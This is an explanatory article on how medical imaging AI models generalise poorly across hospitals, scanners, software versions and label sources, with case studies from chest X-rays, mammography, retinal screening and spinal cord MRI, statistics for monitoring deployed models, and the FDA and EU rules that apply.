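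No characteristic of the studies explained the size of the loss. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes the reviewers as finding no significant effect of the number of images or institutions used in development. Variety in the training data helped a lot in the brain MRI experiments, which held the task constant. The review could easily have missed such a benefit because it compares algorithms for different diseases and parts of the body, many of them tested on small external datasets.

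Published averages probably understate the typical loss in performance. An older Korean review, described in AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation*, found that only 6% of radiology AI studies reported any external test. Researchers have less reason to publish when their model fails elsewhere, and Kelly and colleagues suspect such a bias in their own figures. Results also depend on which external dataset is used. Among the studies Yu and colleagues reviewed, the one with the largest gain on external data used breast ultrasound images of very straightforward cases.

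The newest review, *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), has the opposite bias. It reports losses of 10 to 25% on unseen populations across 50 studies, but it includes only studies that explicitly address shifts between populations. Researchers tend to write such studies when they have a loss to explain or repair. Neither 6% nor 10 to 25% therefore reliably predicts the loss a hospital will see with a particular model.

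Comparing different models can completely hide the loss of performance at a new hospital. In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of software that detects macular degeneration in eye photographs, average sensitivity was 0.91 in nine studies with external validation and 0.90 in five without it. The two groups of studies tested different models, and developers may be more willing to send a strong model to another hospital, so the similar averages don't show that the models transferred without loss.

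### Pneumonia on chest X-rays from three hospital systems

The best-known study of this kind is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia. No test patients from the NIH or Mount Sinai were in the training data.

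| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |
| *Share of X-rays with pneumonia* | *1.2%* | *34.2%* | *1.0%* | |

Each model did significantly worse at the other institution than at the one where it was trained. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the Mount Sinai model's AUC there runs from 0.674 to 0.838, which is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.04.

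The model trained on both collections had the largest measured drop, from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but the 0.931 is misleadingly high. In about 73% of the pairs of ill and healthy patients in the combined test set, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so a model can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

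The same model scored 0.733 and 0.805 when tested within a single institution, where this shortcut does not help. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana is no worse, and is the highest of any model there. The apparent loss of 0.116 therefore seems to come mainly from an inflated internal score.

A network trained to recognise the hospital identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left and right, and its style indicated the hospital, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

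The same problem can arise inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could identify without error whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia appeared in 41% of the ward images and 33% of the emergency ones.

To test whether the pneumonia models used such cues, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but its distribution between the institutions varied:

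| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, both together | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal AUC rose as the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, which is strong evidence that the models used the hospital to make their predictions. The evidence that they performed worse elsewhere as a result is weaker. The AUC in Indiana was highest for the balanced set, but its 95% interval (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps widely with that of the worst set (0.552 to 0.730).

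The study cannot separate the effect of the scanner from the effects of other differences between the hospitals. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because at Mount Sinai a case counted as pneumonia even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

### Labels and dates in veterans' X-rays

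In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) took a network trained on MIMIC, a collection from inpatients at a Boston hospital, and tested it on 259,361 X-rays of outpatients from the Veterans Health Administration in the same city. About 93% of the veterans were men, compared with 52% of the MIMIC patients.

Across 14 labels, the average AUC fell from 0.78 on held-out MIMIC patients to 0.74 on the veterans. AUC fell for ten labels and rose for four. The drop was statistically significant for only two labels: enlargement of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs (0.727 to 0.519), and medical devices visible in the image (0.876 to 0.793). The MIMIC test set had only 293 patients, so other drops, such as the one of 0.095 for fractures, could also be real.

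Some of these changes may come from the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. Chandrashekar and colleagues tried two such programs on the veterans' reports. The first found an enlarged mediastinum in 16.1% of cases and the second in 3.5%. Switching to the second program raised the network's AUC from 0.519 to 0.600 for that label and from 0.753 to 0.862 for an enlarged heart, although the images and the network's outputs had not changed. The increase for an enlarged heart is larger than nearly every drop in the study.

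An average can also conceal large changes in individual findings. *On the limits of cross-domain* (2020) lists AUCs for a model trained on NIH X-rays and tested on a collection from Spain:

| Finding | NIH | Spain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.10 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

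The average of the five is 0.794 in both places. These two collections were also labelled differently, so the gain for pneumonia does not necessarily mean that the model is more accurate on Spanish X-rays.

The year of the X-ray was associated with larger differences in performance than any other characteristic that Chandrashekar and colleagues examined in the veterans' data, including age and sex. The images date from 2010 to 2022, long enough for equipment, patients and reporting habits to change. MIMIC conceals its dates to protect patients, so the researchers could not check whether performance also varied by year in the source data.

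Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found a similar loss without a change of institution. Their model for detecting COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from its original collection, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second collection that continued until January 2022. The collections overlap by almost a year, so the later dates may explain only part of the difference.

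### Ranking and decisions can fail separately

Hospitals act on a model's decisions, which can get worse at a new site even when its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, looks acceptable. The Mount Sinai pneumonia model's AUC was only 0.046 lower in Indiana than at Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues then set a threshold on each test set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. Specificity was 0.43 at Mount Sinai and 0.09 in Indiana, so the model would have flagged 91% of the Indiana patients without pneumonia. The Indiana test set had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the model had to catch 38 of them to reach 95%, so its specificity there depends heavily on one or two difficult patients.

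Hospitals normally receive a threshold with the model, which adds another source of error. When Rahman and colleagues tested glaucoma networks on other datasets, specificity fell to 0.506 for two reasons. The networks ranked patients less well, with mean AUC falling from 0.913 to 0.702, and the threshold from the source dataset did not suit the new images. Networks trained on the ACRIMA collection and tested on the RIM-ONE DL collection found 92% of glaucoma cases but also flagged 81% of healthy eyes.

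Some of the thresholds were arbitrary. On ACRIMA's own validation images, 13 of 15 networks gave every glaucoma image a higher score than every healthy one, so many thresholds separated the two groups perfectly. Those images could not show which thresholds would work with another camera.

Rahman and colleagues reset the thresholds using 10% of each target dataset, or 48 to 70 labelled images, and tested the networks on the other 90%:

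| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the source | 0.726 | 0.506 | 0.616 |
| Reset at the target | 0.609 | 0.670 | 0.639 |

Resetting the threshold mostly exchanged false alarms for missed cases. Using 30% of the target images raised balanced accuracy only to 0.645. That is close to the maximum of about 0.65 that an AUC of 0.702 allows if the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width.

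Rahman and colleagues got slightly better results by improving the ranking. They adjusted the colours of every image to match the source dataset's averages, which raised the AUC to 0.755 and balanced accuracy to 0.664 without a new threshold. Sensitivity still fell, to 0.653. They chose every threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, whereas a screening clinic would more likely set the sensitivity it needs and accept the resulting false alarms.

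### A guarantee for dismissed mammograms

Some developers attach a statistical guarantee to a model's decisions. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick out screening mammograms that could go without a radiologist's review. They calculated an upper limit, at 99% confidence, on the share of women with cancer among those whose mammograms the model picked out. If one of 621 such women has cancer, the observed share is 0.16%, but the upper limit is 1.06%.

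During training, they repeatedly recalculate the dismissal threshold and penalise any image of a cancer that scores below it or only slightly above. They trained this model and an ordinary one on 11,913 examinations from the United States and Australia, then tested both on screening cases from Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada. A fifth of the Canadian cases served to choose thresholds that would keep at least 98% or 95% of cancers for review. The results come from the other 4,797 cases, 119 of them with cancer:

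| Model | Cancers to keep | Cases dismissed | Upper limit on cancer among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98% | Target missed | |
| New training | 98% | 12.95% | 1.06% |
| Ordinary training | 95% | 13.55% | 1.77% |
| New training | 95% | 19.87% | 1.37% |

Shafie and colleagues chose the thresholds and calculated the limits using Canadian cases with known outcomes. This produced a new guarantee without testing the old one, so the results do not show that a guarantee made at one institution holds at another. The old guarantee would be hard to justify even if the images looked the same, because it depends on prevalence. If cancer is twice as common at the new hospital and nothing else differs, roughly twice as many of the dismissed women will have it.

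A new guarantee requires a lot of data. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of dismissed women have cancer, a hospital needs about 460 dismissed cases, none with cancer. If the model dismisses 13% of cases, the hospital has to screen about 3,500 women to get that many. Confirming that a woman was cancer-free also took at least two years of follow-up in the Canadian data.

The threshold is also sensitive to individual cases. It was chosen using one fifth of the Canadian cases, which included only 30 cancers. Meeting the 98% target meant keeping all 30, so the lowest-scoring cancer determined the threshold. The ordinary model may have missed its target because of a single unusual case.

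In Canada, the two models had AUCs of 0.718 and 0.721, which would not have revealed the difference between them. When Shafie and colleagues compared five versions of the training on the American and Australian data, the new method had the lowest AUC (0.714, where the highest was 0.728) but dismissed the most cases at the 98% target (14.3%, against 9.9% for the next best). The number of cases a model can safely dismiss depends mainly on the few cancers with the lowest scores, which have little influence on the AUC.

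### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital with no labelled cases can try to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated, the average probability that a classifier gives its chosen diagnoses should be close to its accuracy.

Calibration often fails when a model is used at a new hospital, which is when an estimate of its accuracy is needed. For the blood cell classifiers that Sharma and Tapadiva tested, average confidence could have overstated accuracy at other laboratories by up to 35 percentage points.

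One refinement estimates accuracy at the new hospital using a confidence cut-off set on source images. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of source images. The developer finds the confidence level that 80% of all source images exceed, then calculates the share of the new hospital's images that exceed it. If 60% do, the estimated accuracy is 60%. This corrects for overconfidence already present at the source, but the estimate is still too high if the new scanner makes the classifier more confident in its mistakes.

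Estimates can also use the images themselves. Elyasi and colleagues did this in a heart ultrasound study, but their predictions were too optimistic for the most unusual collection of images.

None of these methods can detect annotation shift. For the veterans' X-rays, the measured AUC depended on which program had extracted the labels from the reports, but any estimate based only on the images and the network's outputs would have been the same for both programs.

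### Interpreting a single external result

A very low external score can result from a problem with the test data. Rahman and colleagues also tested their glaucoma networks on a fourth collection, G1020, where the average AUC was 0.493, no better than guessing. Domain shift alone does not explain this, because networks trained on G1020 itself reached only 0.523 on other images from that collection. Either G1020's labels depend on something not visible in the cropped photographs, or preparing the images removed the relevant information.

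A high score can also be misleading if the model relies on a shortcut that works at every hospital tested. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube could pass external validation at many hospitals yet miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

A good result at one hospital is weak evidence that a model will work at the next. The Mount Sinai pneumonia model's AUC fell by 0.046 in Indiana and by 0.085 at the NIH, although pneumonia was about equally rare in both collections. By the calculation used earlier for four hospitals, if a model passes at one randomly chosen hospital, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail at no more than 95% of all hospitals.

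## Systems in clinical and research use

A model that passes external validation can still fail later, because hospitals replace scanners, upgrade software and change how they select patients. Clinics also produce images that test datasets tend to leave out, such as photographs too low in quality for a model to analyze.

### A software upgrade on mammography machines

Researchers in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, ran a commercial model called Mia on 55,916 breast screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and a positive result means recalling the woman for more tests. The examinations were archived, so Mia's output did not affect anyone's care.

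Mia's developer had trained it on images from four manufacturers' machines but had not evaluated it on the machine model Grampian used, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. With the developer's threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. The AUC was 0.95, so Mia ranked the examinations well and the main problem was the threshold, which was also part of the problem in the glaucoma tests.

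The developer then set a higher threshold using local cases. With this threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, on different dates. From the technical data stored with each image, the researchers found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade to the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Before upgrade | After upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
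| First human reader, monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader, sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |

A change in the patients is an unlikely explanation, because the upgrades happened at different times and the human readers' results stayed about the same. Mia itself did not change during the study.

The developer finally set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. On 45,444 examinations kept for testing, these thresholds lowered Mia's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, down from 298, and its recalls per cancer fell from 74 to 21. The first human reader found 261 of the cancers, with nine recalls per cancer.

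This repair required more data than most hospitals could supply. The developer needed 16,204 local examinations, plus 35 extra cancer cases from one machine because too few women had been diagnosed since the upgrade.

The same service later used AI during live screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that using AI in 2023 led to 11 cancer diagnoses beyond the 106 from routine screening. However, an old computer system failed to send 4,992 examinations to the model, and another 1,260 were of types the model does not accept. Together these made up 36% of the eligible examinations, and they would have needed human readers even in a service that relied on the model.

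### Twelve screening sites in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography model at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The model processed 9,266 new examinations, but its results did not influence care.

They chose the first thresholds using data mostly from 2016. They also decided that the model's recall rate should exceed the first reader's by no more than two percentage points. After about two weeks it was far above that limit in both screening services, so they raised the thresholds:

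| | Model, first threshold | Reader, same period | Model, new threshold | Reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new threshold brought service 1 to the limit but left service 2 more than five points above the first reader. The AUC was 0.98, as on the older data, so the model's ranking had not noticeably worsened.

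Newer machines probably explain part of the change. In the older data, the model recalled 10.9% of women examined on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% on an earlier Hologic machine. Two models from different companies therefore recalled too many women on the same type of machine. Kelly and colleagues also found that the human readers had become more specific since 2016 and that the mix of cases had changed, which may also have contributed.

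### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's model for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. They observed and interviewed the nurses who photographed patients' retinas. A specialist elsewhere normally read the photographs, which could take ten weeks, while the model could produce a result within ten minutes.

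Google's medical AI model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones rather than risk a wrong answer. Nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses also spent time retaking photographs, sometimes of eyes they believed to be healthy. Slow internet caused further delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

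In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records, instead of automatically referring the patient. This avoided some unnecessary journeys without changing the model.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of the model in Thailand's national screening programme, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, for reasons that included unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. A clinic has to plan for all of these referrals and cannot estimate their number from the accuracy figure.

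### Checking each release of a spinal cord model

Replacing a model with a new version can also change the measurements. Researchers use the Spinal Cord Toolbox, which is free software, to measure the spinal cord's cross-sectional area. If a new version draws the cord's edge slightly further out, a patient measured with the old version last year and the new one this year will seem to have gained tissue.

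Karthik, Bédard and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord*, describe an automatic check for such changes. It starts whenever the developers publish a new version of the cord model:

1. A program downloads a fixed set of scans from 49 healthy volunteers, each with six types of MRI scan.
2. It runs the new model on all 294 scans and calculates the cord's average area in the upper neck.
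3. For each volunteer, it calculates the standard deviation of the area across the six scan types. A low value is better, because the cord is the same size in every scan.
4. It plots the results beside those of earlier versions and publishes them with the release.

If the drift is too large, the developers review the training data and methods. Otherwise the new version becomes the standard for later comparisons. Karthik and colleagues give no numerical limit for acceptable drift, so how much is too much remains a matter of judgement.

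The version released in 2025 was trained on scans from 75 sites, including scans of many patients, while the previous version, by Bédard and colleagues, was trained only on scans of healthy volunteers. The new version had the lowest average spread across scan types of the three models compared. The table shows its accuracy against reference outlines. Volume error is a reasonable guide to area error, since volume is the area added up along the cord.

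| Test scans | Dice, previous version | Dice, 2025 version | Volume error, previous version | Volume error, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers (294) | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.05% | −0.76% |
| Multiple sclerosis (36) | 0.94 | 0.96 | −10.12% | −5.34% |
| Compressed cord (39) | 0.91 | 0.96 | −11.91% | −2.51% |
| Injured cord (60) | 0.74 | 0.93 | −28.81% | +1.75% |

Measured volume changed by less than one percentage point in healthy volunteers but by about 30 points in patients with injured cords. For an injured cord with a true volume of 10 mL, the average errors would give 7.1 mL with the old version and 10.2 mL with the new one, an apparent increase of 43%. The automatic check uses only healthy volunteers, so it could not have detected this improvement and would also have missed an equally large deterioration. Karthik and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest adding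 patients to the test set.

They also provide factors for converting healthy people's measurements from DeepSeg, the older program, to the new version. If the factor for area were 1.05, an old value of 70 mm² would become 73.5 mm². The factors are nearly constant along the measured part of the cord but may not suit patients, because in injured cords DeepSeg underestimated volume by about 14% and the new version overestimated it by about 2%.

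The developers use each version to outline new scans, correct the mistakes by hand and train the next version on the results. To test whether they could skip the corrections, they trained a model on the 2025 version's uncorrected outlines. It underestimated cord area on all six scan types and was slightly less consistent between them. Skipping the corrections to save labour could therefore gradually reduce the measured areas over successive versions.

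### How to monitor a model

A hospital can begin by recording the scanner, its software version, the imaging protocol and the model version for every image. The Grampian researchers needed these records to find the cause of the jumps. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) used similar records from routine test images to compare mammography machines across the United Kingdom.

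The next step is to track the shares of images that the model flags and rejects, separately for each scanner and software version. This doesn't require waiting for diagnoses, so it can reveal a problem within days or weeks. If the shares change, comparing the model's results with those of human readers helps to show whether the cause is a change in the patients rather than a problem with the model.

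An alarm needs a limit chosen in advance. Suppose five machines each perform 300 examinations a month, about the volume in Grampian, and the model normally flags 13%. That is 39 examinations per machine each month, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.13 × 0.87) = 5.8. A limit of three standard deviations above normal, which means an alarm at 57 or more, would produce about one false alarm every eight years across the five machines. A limit of two standard deviations would produce one or two a year. At the rates seen after the Grampian upgrade, Mia would have flagged 71 to 116 of the 300, enough to exceed either limit in the first full month.

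The flag rate is much less useful for detecting missed disease. In the Grampian test set, only 277 of the 5,896 women Mia flagged for recall had a cancer found at screening. If Mia had missed all 277, its recall rate would have fallen only from 13.0% to 12.4%, too small a change to trigger any sensibly set alarm.

Experts therefore also have to read a sample of cases without seeing the model's answer, including cases that the model did not flag. For rare diseases, a simple random sample is inefficient. Mia dismissed 39,548 test examinations, of which 26 were from women with a cancer found at screening, so 1,000 of them chosen at random would include fewer than one of those 26 on average. A more efficient sample would include, say, one in ten of the examinations that scored just below the threshold and one in 200 of the rest. To estimate the total number of missed cancers, the hospital would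 then count each one found in the first group as ten and each one found in the second as 200.

Segmentation is easier to monitor because an expert can compare the model's outline with the anatomy in every scan.

When an alarm sounds, the hospital can return to human reading while it looks for the cause. Rerunning the model on a fixed set of old images shows whether the model has changed. If its outputs are the same as before, the cause is probably in the new images or patients.

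### Detecting a fall in sensitivity

Suppose that a model's sensitivity is 90% and the hospital wants to know if it falls to 80%. Only patients with the disease provide information about sensitivity. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of diseased patients it needs is about

(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 69

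The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and 80% chances. The total number of patients depends on how common the disease is:

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Diseased patients needed | Total if half have the disease | Total if 8 in 1,000 have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 138 | 8,600 |
| 85% | 253 | 506 | 31,600 |

Screening finds roughly eight cancers per 1,000 women. At Grampian's rate of about 1,550 examinations a month, detecting the larger fall would take five and a half months, and detecting the smaller one would take 20 months. If only one of five equally busy machines were affected, the larger fall would take more than two years to detect from that machine's cases.

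The London trial found 73 cancers at its 12 sites. With that many cases, an estimated sensitivity of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points. Kelly and colleagues recommend 150 to 200 cancers found at screening for each group of patients, which would reduce the margin to five points. They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at their own detection rate of eight per 1,000 it would take about 19,000 to 25,000.

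### What regulators require

A model can be approved for sale without having been shown to work at several hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* cites a count of radiology devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by June 2024. Of the 717 devices with available documents, 208 (29%) had been tested clinically at all, and only 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrived. The FDA assesses whether the evidence suits each device's intended use and sets no general minimum number of hospitals for testing.

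US law allows a developer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* for planned updates. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could, for example, cover retraining for a new scanner. Such updates need testing because a new version can behave differently at an old threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that developers of approved mammography models update them regularly.

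Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. A gradual loss of sensitivity could easily go unreported, because people may not connect a late diagnosis with the model. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encourages developers to plan for performance monitoring.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse safety and performance data throughout a device's life. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software that needs an outside body's approval. The training and test data must reflect the setting where the system will be used, although the Act does not specify how many hospitals the data must come from. Systems must record events automatically, manufacturers must have a monitoring plan, and hospitals must monitor how the system operates and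 keep its logs for at least six months. A change to the system does not require a new assessment if the manufacturer specified it at the first assessment.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. The monitoring duties under the Medical Device Regulation apply in either case.

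### Diagnoses that arrive late or never

A model's measured sensitivity can be much higher before later diagnoses are counted. In older data from five English screening services, Google's model flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found. When Kelly and colleagues also counted cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months, between screening rounds or at the next one, sensitivity fell to 54.1%. Some of these cancers may have been invisible or absent at the first examination, so the model could not have been expected to flag them all. But a service that monitors its model monthly sees only figures like the 91.3%, because the later diagnoses have not yet been made.

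If both the model and the human reader dismiss a case, the patient usually has no further tests, so a missed disease may never be recorded as an error. In the Thai clinics, a patient whose photograph was rejected and who did not travel to the specialist would have had no diagnosis to compare with the model's output.

Missed diagnoses can make a model appear to improve as care gets worse. Suppose that 100 patients have a disease and the model flags 80 of them, all of whom get a diagnosis. Human readers find 15 of the other 20, so the recorded sensitivity is 80/95, or 84%. If the readers later come to trust the model and find only five of those 20, the recorded sensitivity rises to 80/85, or 94%. The model still finds 80 of the 100, but ten more patients are left undiagnosed.

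Follow-up through a cancer registry would reveal some of these cases, but often years after the scanner or model had changed again. Measurements such as spinal cord area cannot be checked against a later diagnosis, and agreement between scans does not prove that they are right.
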